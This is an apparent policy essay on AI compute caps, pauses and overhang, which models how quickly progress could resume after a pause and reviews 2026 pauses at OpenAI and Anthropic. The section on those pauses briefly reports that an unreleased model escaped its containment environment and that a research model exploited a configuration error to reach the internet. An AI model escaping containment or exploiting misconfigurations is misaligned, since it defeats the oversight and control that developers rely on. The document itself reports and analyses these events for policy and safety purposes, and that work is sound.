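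Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this threshold with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the 15% needed, but it has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

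The AI Futures model addresses this question through research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated coding, a project runs short of compute for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but in 38% of simulations each doubling takes less time. The group's 2026 update made very fast takeoffs less likely because the model now accounts for developers having to train a new system before they benefit from better software.

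The central disagreement is over whether AI labour can replace experiments. A thousand automated researchers would achieve little more than a hundred if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which suggests that experiments are hard to do without. However, a developer with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of both the slowdown paper and Cunningham's, and Cheryl Wu have tried to measure how well labour substitutes for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

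This makes the starting date of a compute limit important. If the limit begins while people still do most of the research, the delay could be close to what the slowdown model predicts. If it begins once AI can do the research itself, the chips already in data centres may be enough to keep progress going, so stopping the supply of new ones may achieve little. Given the 38% figure, relying on a late limit to produce a long delay seems unwise.

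### How a fixed cap wears away

The simplest compute limit is a cap on the size of training runs. It becomes weaker over time because algorithms keep improving. The time it takes for effective compute to grow 1,000-fold is:

> years = ln 1,000 ÷ (ln yearly growth in compute + ln yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and reaches a 1,000-fold gain in about 2.6 years. With training compute capped, effective compute grows only 3x a year, and the same gain takes 6.3 years. If the cap also halves the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, to about 1.7x a year, the gain takes 12.6 years. The cap delays this level of effective compute by 3.7 years, or by 10 if it also slows algorithmic progress this much.

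Which figure is closer depends partly on what the cap covers. A limit on individual training runs still lets developers buy more chips and run more experiments. In the slowdown paper's equations, algorithms would then improve as quickly as before, and the 1,000-fold gain would take 6.3 years. It would take 12.6 years if experimental compute grew half as fast. If governments froze all research compute, algorithmic progress would keep slowing as ideas became harder to find, and the gain would take about 21 years if *β* is 0.3 and 56 years if it is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues use only the ratio of *λ* to *β* in their forecast, so their results don't show which value is more realistic.

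The 3x rate is also very uncertain. It matches a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues list that estimate with two for all of model development, 3.5x from Whitfill's team and 10x from a 2026 study by Ho. The 3.5x estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9x to 37x. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for about 2.1x a year at the frontier between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues give slightly different figures for that work, 2.5x at the frontier and 1.5x for small models.

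The table shows how many years a 1,000-fold gain takes at each rate.

| Algorithmic progress per year | No cap, compute grows 5x a year | Cap on training compute | Cap that also halves the log rate of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.4 | 17.0 | 34.1 |
| 2.1x | 2.9 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 3x | 2.6 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 3.5x | 2.4 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 10x | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The rate of algorithmic progress makes little difference while compute is growing so fast, but it matters a great deal once compute is capped. A cap that has no effect on research delays the gain by more than 13 years if algorithms improve 1.5x a year, but by only about 15 months if they improve 10x a year. The delay is also shorter if compute growth would have slowed anyway. With algorithms improving 3x a year, it falls from 3.7 years to 2.4 if compute would otherwise have grown only 2x a year.

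The 10x estimate is the newest, but it relies on uncertain estimates of how much compute developers have used since 2024. Some of the recent gain may also have been a one-time jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as 10x more pretraining compute. If that gain falls within a short measurement period, it could make the yearly rate look higher than developers can sustain.

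### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

All of these rates come from years in which developers were also using far more compute, so they may not hold under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct past gains one innovation at a time. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much more compute the older methods needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

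Two changes mattered more as training runs grew. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design used in today's language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolation to the scale of 2023 training runs suggests that an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. The second change was the "Chinchilla" approach to scaling, in which developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

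Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". On an extreme reading, only the other 12% of progress would continue under a cap. Algorithms would then improve by about 9% a year, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 80 years.

That is almost certainly too long. If researchers under a cap discovered a successor to the Transformer, developers would still get its benefits at the permitted size, and those could be large. They would lose only the further benefits of using it in larger runs. Researchers might also miss some ideas that work best at large scale, because these can look unimpressive in small tests.

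The evidence also has gaps. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study did not test better training data or any innovation after 2023. Its results suggest that a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but they don't show whether the rate would fall by half, as in the last column of the table, or by much more or less.

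Where governments should set the cap also depends on whether innovations help more at larger scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on comparing models across tests, distinguishes two cases. If innovations help equally at every scale, capability at a fixed training budget improves by the same amount whether the budget is large or small. If they help more at larger scales, the paper notes that the improvement may grow substantially with the budget. In that case, a high cap would allow more capable models at the start and would also lose its effect faster than a low one.

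### Why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, has proposed a low cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement might have to last for decades.

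Chip limits alone would probably not hold for that long. If algorithms become 100 times more efficient, developers can get the results of a 10^24 FLOP training run from a 10^22 FLOP run, which nobody would monitor. That improvement would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled every year, and two years if it grew tenfold every year.

The coalition could respond by lowering its limits, which the proposal allows. But to offset ten years of progress at 3x a year, the upper limit would have to fall by a factor of almost 60,000, to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could finish a run of that size in about five hours. Inspectors can realistically monitor frontier training today because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they could not monitor every individual chip.

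For this reason, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models on ordinary computers, for example, would make verification harder because inspectors could no longer find developers by looking for specialised chips. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year and these rules cut its logarithmic rate to a quarter, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 25 years instead of 6.3.

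Research limits also offer some protection against a software-driven takeoff, which the slowdown model leaves out. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI systems, and without research limits, developers could use those systems to look for better algorithms.

However, forbidden research is much harder to detect than a large data centre. The proposal relies on legal bans, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and it's unclear how well these would work against an idea that a few people can develop in private. The limits also have to apply almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American frontier in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They acknowledge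 that the political will for a worldwide agreement does not yet exist.

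## How could a pause make later progress faster?

The delays calculated so far assume that the limit stays in force. Once it ends, developers may make up some of the lost time, because chips, money and ideas can accumulate while training is on hold. A pause could therefore give people more time at today's level of AI but somewhat less later, when systems are more capable and extra time may be more useful.

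### What can accumulate during a pause

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. Other writers use the word more loosely, for at least four things.

The most familiar way a pause could make later progress faster is by building up spare hardware for training. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, assumes that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years during a pause, as it did from 2006 to 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain for training immediately.

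Developers can also have spare hardware for running models, because training a model takes far more chips at once than running it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guesses that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and needs about eight to run, so the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. If a future model can do AI research, its developer can put many copies to work as researchers as soon as training finishes. A policy that limits training runs but not chip sales makes this surplus larger.

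Unspent money could speed up later progress if it lets a developer pay for a much larger training run than any so far. A sudden rise in investment has the same effect without a pause, so Stein-Perlman leaves this case aside.

The last form is algorithms that nobody has yet applied at scale. Some innovations help much more in large training runs, so researchers under a cap might discover a method and get most of its benefit only when the cap is lifted. Training data can accumulate too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers a pause in which companies must spend all their compute on serving customers, and warns that companies might generate data beforehand for later use. Company staff could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

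### From an argument against slowing down to a problem for pause plans

The concern is older than any serious proposal for a pause. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists it among the reasons people gave for not slowing AI. They argued that fast work now might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. In early 2023 the dispute was mostly about what safety researchers should publish. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano thought that if researchers avoided the technique, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be more abrupt when they found out.

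In September 2023, Belrose argued that a realistic government-imposed pause would restrict AI software but not chip development, because chips have so many other uses, and that politics would probably make the pause end rapidly or haphazardly. She expected the resulting overhang to add more risk than the extra safety research would remove.

People who want to slow AI also raise this problem. The AI Futures Project favours an international agreement, but notes that such an agreement could keep a lot of compute out of capability research, and that takeoff might be very fast if it then broke down. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 forum post, still lists the danger from stockpiled compute as an open question.

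### Resuming at the old rate or returning to the old curve

Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause makes every later level of capability arrive two years late, and takeoff is no faster than before. In the other, developers return to where they would have been without the pause as soon as they are allowed, so two years' worth of progress arrives at once and there is no lasting delay. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

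Catch-up of the second kind needs two conditions. The first is that the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it. If the limit stays in place and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what developers could do without it. A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival country's progress alarms the government into repealing it. A limit that rises gradually would instead release the spare compute in stages.

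The second condition is that developers can use the extra compute immediately. Stein-Perlman asks whether a laboratory could quickly do a training run of 10^28 FLOP without wasting most of the compute. The laboratory would probably do better if it had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, since developers learn from each generation.

A pause also interrupts the ways AI progress speeds up further progress. Better models accelerate research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and produce useful data. Developers who pause lose some of these benefits, so AI is unlikely to catch up fully to where it would have been without the pause. But a pause could also help it catch up, by preventing the appearance of a frightening new model that might have led the public or governments to slow AI down.

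Some restrictions create little or no overhang of this kind. If a policy makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of ideas, developers don't have a stock of cheap chips to use when it ends.

### A year's pause with compute still growing

The economist Li Gan has a model that falls between Stein-Perlman's two extremes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts the clock when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone that the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. It ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between these points, according to two equations:

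> K = K₀ × e^(Gt)
>
> dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

*K* is the laboratory's compute after *t* months, and *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research. Gan sets the growth rate *G* so that compute doubles every six months. The exponent *ε* is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. *φ(F)* is the research productivity of a model with capability *F*, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research.

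In the first equation, compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory or the government does, so a laboratory that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. By the second equation, it then does research twice as fast as it would have a year earlier at the same level of capability.

At full speed, the takeoff in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. The following calculation finds how long it lasts after a 12-month pause at the start. Since compute quadruples every year and research speed depends on its square root, research speed doubles every 12 months, apart from the effect of better models. The laboratory has to pass through the same levels of capability with or without the pause, so *φ(F)* cancels out, and the total research input has to be the same. If *T* is the month in which takeoff ends:

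> 2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 2^(18/12) − 2^0
>
> 2^(T/12) = 2 + 2.83 − 1 = 3.83
>
> T = 23.2 months

If compute keeps growing during the pause, takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18 once research resumes. It ends in month 23.2, so a 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months, as Gan also reports. If compute stops growing too, the laboratory resumes where it left off, and takeoff still lasts 18 months and ends in month 30, a year later than without the pause.

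The same calculation for pauses of other lengths, with compute still growing, gives:

| Pause at the start | Length of takeoff after the pause | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A longer pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by more, but it also makes takeoff faster once the pause is over. An analyst using a scenario grid would have to change both the timeline and the takeoff speed.

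Whether a year-long pause appears to make takeoff faster or slower depends on when it begins. If the laboratory stops just before reaching the Automated Coder, that milestone arrives a year late and takeoff lasts 11.2 months, which looks like longer timelines with a faster takeoff. If it stops just after, the milestone arrives on time and takeoff lasts 23.2 months including the pause, which looks like a slower takeoff. The scenarios get different labels even though the two pauses are almost identical. Analysts can avoid this by recording how long AI spends at each level of capability.

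These figures rest on judgements. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan chose the exponent as an illustration. If it were 0.25, the same pause would delay the end of takeoff by 7.6 months, and if it were 1, by 2.8 months. A slower takeoff leaves more time to catch up, so if takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, a year's pause would delay its end by only two months.

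The weakest assumption is probably that compute keeps growing at the same rate. The six-month doubling time matches the growth in training compute since the early 2010s, but companies might not keep investing at that pace if they couldn't train new models, which would make catch-up weaker. However, a company that spends the pause using all its chips to serve customers could earn a lot of money and buy more chips. Gan's model also leaves out ideas that researchers have during the pause, which would make catch-up stronger.

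### How a laboratory could avoid catching up

Extra compute speeds up research only if the laboratory uses it for research. Gan expresses this as the replay identity:

> x₀ × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here *x₀* is the usual research share, *τ* is the length of the delay and *u* is the time since the laboratory started or restarted development. The left side is the research compute of a laboratory that began *τ* months late, has more compute and devotes a smaller share of it to research. The right side is the research compute of a laboratory that never paused. The two are equal, so the late laboratory reaches every level of capability exactly *τ* months late and takes the usual time to move from one level to the next.

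In Gan's scenario, the laboratory normally spends half of its compute on capability research. After a year's delay it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original path with one eighth of the new total. That frees 37.5% of its compute for safety research or customers, on top of the share they usually get.

After a pause followed by a replay, progress resumes at the old rate, as in Stein-Perlman's first model, even though compute has kept growing. Whether a pause speeds up takeoff therefore depends partly on the rules that apply afterwards. In the example, takeoff lasts 11.2 months with no rule on research compute and 18 months with a cap of one eighth.

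Belrose objects that even a gradual phase-out can't fully solve the problem, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true of any phase-out that returns developers to their old curve. The replay avoids this by keeping them a year behind throughout, so the cap has to last for the whole of takeoff. The replay leaves the overhang in place but unused, so if the government dropped the cap at any point and the laboratory went back to its usual research share, research speed would double immediately.

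Gan also gives figures for a year's pause in which research compute goes to safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% if the laboratory then replays the original path, and to 20% if it returns to its full research share. Part of the difference probably comes from the extra months of safety research during the slower takeoff, though the comparison isn't exact because the pauses start six weeks apart. The risk figures, like the length of takeoff, depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

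### Pausing software work while chips and budgets grow

Some pauses would restrict research on better algorithms but not spending or hardware. Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a contribution to the pause debate, examines how this could raise the peak speed of takeoff. The model adds up three sources of capability:

> capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

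Each source has a fixed amount of room to grow, and takeoff begins when their combined contributions reach a set level. If software contributes less by that point, money or hardware must have contributed more. Developers then enter takeoff with more software improvements left to make. This matters because software has the most room to grow of the three, and AI researchers can use up that room fastest.

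The speed at the start of takeoff, which is also the peak, is:

> takeoff speed = Σ (initial room to grow × fraction remaining × rate of use)

The sum covers all three sources. For software, the rate at which improvements are used up rises with the fourth root of investment. Riché assumes that 100 times the spending produces a training cluster that can run ten times as many copies of the finished model. He also assumes that 100 times as many copies do only ten times as much research, because they are clones of one another. Using up software improvements ten times as fast therefore takes 10,000 times the investment.

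To see how the two effects combine, suppose a pause on software work leaves software efficiency 100 times lower when takeoff begins, and developers make up the difference by spending 100 times more. Two extra orders of magnitude of software improvement are then available, and developers use up the remaining improvement about 3.2 times as fast, so the software part of takeoff speed more than triples.

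Riché simulated faster investment, not a pause, but he expects a pause to have a similar effect. When developers use up the room for investment three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of running more copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so almost all of the increase comes from that assumed effect.

The model's results are illustrations, not forecasts. Riché set some of its parameters arbitrarily and says that it may greatly overstate the effect of running more copies. A commenter also objects to treating the room for investment as fixed, arguing that the fraction of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run is what matters, and that the room for investment doubles every couple of years as spending on chip production grows.

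The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the effect depends on what the pause covers. In the model, a software pause speeds up takeoff because investment or hardware keeps growing and triggers takeoff anyway. Spending more early on doesn't change the peak speed if investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. A pause that also held back hardware and spending would avoid most of the problem.

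### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

If a pause saves up progress for later, then speeding AI up now should use some of that progress early. Riché applies this reasoning to software and suggests that getting more out of existing models could be good for safety because it might lower the peak speed of takeoff.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects such arguments on the grounds that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. For a few years, only a small group of people knew that this worked. Once it became public, laboratories trained models to do it, which made them considerably more capable. On this view, the years before the technique became public were a useful delay.

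Both sides could be right about different discoveries. If capability grows exponentially and its growth depends only on its current level, a discovery worth a year of progress brings every later level forward by a year. But if later progress also depends on chip factories and data centres that take a fixed time to build, a discovery that makes today's AI a year more advanced might bring dangerous AI forward by only six months. Society would then lose a year at the current level and get six months back later, which breaks even only if the later time is twice as valuable.

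In Gan's scenario, the pause adds 12 months at the level of the Automated Coder and shortens the rest of takeoff by 6.8 months. It is a net loss only if each month lost from later takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 months of pause.

Time near the end of takeoff may well be worth that much. Stein-Perlman thinks it is more valuable for safety than earlier time, because researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. But in this example, about 5.9 of the 6.8 months lost come from the lower half of the capability range. The upper half shrinks only from 2.9 months to 2.1, because a year's extra growth in compute makes less difference to a laboratory that is already moving fast.

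### Whether speed itself is dangerous

In Gan's model, catching up after a pause can even reduce risk. Running an AI system of a given capability adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger system adds a separate risk. A laboratory that moves faster after a pause spends less time running each of the later, more dangerous systems. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it, because the laboratory would spend the pause running a system that was already dangerous.

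This result assumes that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a week. But Belrose believes that nearly all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, because in a slow one researchers can test each system, correct it, and use it to help align the next. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

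Changing that one assumption in Gan's scenario shows how much this matters. If each advance becomes twice as dangerous when the laboratory makes it twice as fast, and safety research still achieves nothing, the same pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78% instead of lowering it to 70%.

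## How strong is the evidence for catch-up after a pause?

The models in the last section show how a pause could speed up later progress, but most of their results follow from their assumptions. Better evidence would come from technologies whose development stopped and restarted, or from the pauses that AI companies have tried.

### A search through other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress in 2023. The graphs came from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's average cost and how much of it people produce, and from 21 case studies in an AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in progress.

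He looked for technologies that followed a clear trend, paused, and then grew fast enough to return to the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to cause the pause, and better inputs had to drive the recovery, as better chips might after an AI pause. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

Heninger's short answer was no. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 and wasn't broken again until 1947. Large gains came only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years. During the Second World War, industry had turned to other work while engines kept improving, and private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. The record never quite returned to its pre-war trend, and it soon stalled again. Heninger adds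 that people have spent relatively little on record-breaking cars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

On a graph, the capacity of optical cables looks even more like catch-up, but the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the delayed generation needed three at once. Progress in particle accelerators has also come in bursts, each from a new design.

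Heninger examined Prohibition, which stopped legal alcohol sales in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Industry became more efficient in those years, so alcohol could have been much cheaper to make afterwards. He found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or slower, though he thinks an overhang is plausible enough to consider.

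### Objections to the survey

Some readers thought Heninger had found examples of overhang and then explained them away. Jet engines improved while car speed records stood still, and cars then quickly became much faster, which is the mechanism people fear for AI. Heninger points out that supporters of nuclear power hope deregulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper, whereas extending the 1960s cost trend to the present would make them a million times cheaper. His critics reply that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If the rules were relaxed, growth might be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, then unusually fast.

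Part of this dispute is about what counts as catch-up. Heninger looked first for curves that rejoin their old trend, but a pause can speed up later progress without returning it to that trend. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause leaves AI permanently 5.2 months behind but shortens takeoff by more than a third. The definition doesn't fully explain the dispute, however, because Heninger says the land speed record is the only case he found of faster growth after a pause with an outside cause.

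A bigger weakness is that he doesn't say how many of his graphs contain a relevant pause, one imposed from outside while the inputs kept improving. A single case of faster growth would be strong evidence against catch-up if there were 200 such graphs, but if there were only five, it would be a rate of one in five.

One of his explanations is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. He gives the example of recombinant DNA, where scientists halted experiments in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. This makes a sudden end to an AI pause less likely, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if a pause did end suddenly.

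The naval treaties between the world wars are another possible precedent. From 1922 to 1936, they held back the building of battleships, while aircraft, which they did not limit, kept improving. The United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly, and one set of figures puts its naval tonnage in 1945 at almost six times the 1940 level. Heninger later found something like an overhang in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but not in those of the other great powers. The data were very poor, mixing warships with support vessels and sometimes wrong by a factor of about ten. The war is also enough to explain the American buildup, since the United States would have built many carriers to fight Japan with or without the earlier treaties.

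A reader of the AI Impacts post raised the objection that is hardest to answer from the survey. Most technologies may develop no overhang because they are limited by research on the technology itself. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. In that case, AI could differ from nearly every technology in Heninger's sample.

### What limits catch-up in AI

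The overhang from a pause can look huge under some assumptions. Suppose that during a three-year pause, the computing a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each quadruple every year, while the budget for the largest training run doubles every year. Developers would then have 64 × 64 × 8, or about 33,000, times as much effective compute for their first run after the pause as for their largest run before it.

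That estimate of catch-up can't be sensible, because it implies that the pause would put developers far ahead of where they would have been without it. With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, three years without a pause would bring a combined gain of only about 3,400 times.

More moderate assumptions give a smaller overhang. The table uses Belrose's hardware figure, a doubling every 2.5 years, and converts each gain into years of progress at the normal rate of 15x a year.

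| During a three-year pause | Gain in effective compute | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets double yearly, algorithms improve 3x a year | About 500x | 2.3 years |
| Budgets double yearly, algorithms improve at half the log rate | About 95x | 1.7 years |
| Budgets stay flat, algorithms improve at half the log rate | About 12x | 0.9 years |

Developers could therefore make up about a third to three quarters of the lost progress after the pause, depending mostly on how much the pause discourages investment and research.

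Heninger expects a pause to reduce both investment in AI and the number of skilled people working on it. New technologies depend on investors' hopes, and even a temporary ban would encourage investors to look elsewhere. Money might return quickly when the ban ended, but skilled people would take longer, because some would have changed careers and students would have chosen other fields. He also expects chips to improve more slowly, since AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, another type of AI chip.

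The strength of these effects would depend on how long the pause lasts and whether companies can still earn money from existing models. Chip makers plan factories years ahead, so a short pause would barely change their output. A ten-year pause that made investors doubt whether training would ever resume would change it much more.

Spare compute also can't fully replace the experience and better research tools that a laboratory would have gained without the pause. A laboratory that skips a generation of models has to find and fix two generations' problems at once. More chips can speed up experiments, but some steps have to happen in order.

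### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

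OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running frontier models inside the company. It ended on 1 October.

Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower, applying to the pretraining of its next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei too expects to recover some of the lost time this way, but by no means all of it. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic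 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Neither company appears to have published how much compute it added during its pause. Their compute probably kept growing, since chips ordered months earlier would still have arrived, but over such short periods the growth makes little difference. The next table assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario. The last column shows how much later the company would reach the capability it would otherwise have had a year after the pause began.

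| Pause | Length | Growth in compute meanwhile | Delay remaining after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 5% | 7 days |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 4% | 5 to 6 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least 42 days | At least 17% | At least 21 days |

Even if catch-up were as strong as in Gan's scenario, the companies would regain between five days and three weeks over a year. Nobody could detect that from release dates, which move by weeks or months for other reasons. At the end of September, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

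Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. That was less than seven weeks after training resumed. It is unclear whether this was catch-up, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when these models would have appeared without the pause, or how much of the work on them came from the version OpenAI had held back.

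Anthropic has also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases aren't evidence for or against catch-up, because the postponed training run is for a later model and isn't due to begin until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and can't check the new one. It still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic told prospective investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

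*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic, but it is a very weak test of catch-up, because investors don't give up on AI and chip makers don't cancel factories over six weeks. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, after disclosing the delay.

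The pauses also changed how the companies work. OpenAI restarted with tighter security and no internet access for its research environments, so even an accurate measurement of its speed in October would combine the effects of the pause and the new rules. To measure catch-up, a company would have to track the capability of its best internal models and the compute behind them before a pause and for at least a year afterward. The September pause shows that a company can stop and restart frontier training within two weeks, but a laboratory that had been idle for years might not restart as easily.

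### Would faster progress later cancel the benefit of delay?

Belrose thinks extra time with today's AI is a poor substitute for time with more capable systems, because alignment research depends on feedback from testing models. A pause would confine researchers to models that she thinks they can already align fairly well. In 2023, she found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was.

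She treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment, because alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She believes their mostly theoretical work achieved little and left behind some misleading ideas, and she expects the same of a pause. She also thinks takeoff will be slow unless something disrupts it, partly because each increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement than the last, and that a pause would put this fairly safe default at risk.

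However fast AI progresses afterwards, a pause delays dangerous AI if it would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. For example, if dangerous AI was three years away, a five-year pause delays it by at least two years.

There is also a limit to how much later time a pause can remove. Catch-up might return developers to their old path, but it shouldn't put them ahead of it. The time lost from takeoff therefore can't exceed the length of the pause, and it obviously can't exceed the length of the takeoff either. Suppose that the pause lasts three years and catch-up is as strong as possible:

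- If takeoff would have lasted one year, the world gains three years at today's level and loses at most one year of takeoff. The pause does harm only if a month of takeoff is worth more than three months now.
- If takeoff would have lasted ten years, the world gains three years and loses at most three. The pause does harm if a month of takeoff is worth more than a month now.

The overhang therefore gives people who already expect a fast takeoff little reason to oppose a pause, since they have little takeoff time to lose. Belrose's position is more consistent because she expects a slow takeoff. But unless speed is dangerous in itself, her argument still requires a month of takeoff to be worth more than a month of pause. The weaker the catch-up, the larger this difference must be. In Gan's scenario, a month of takeoff would have to be worth about 1.8 months of pause.

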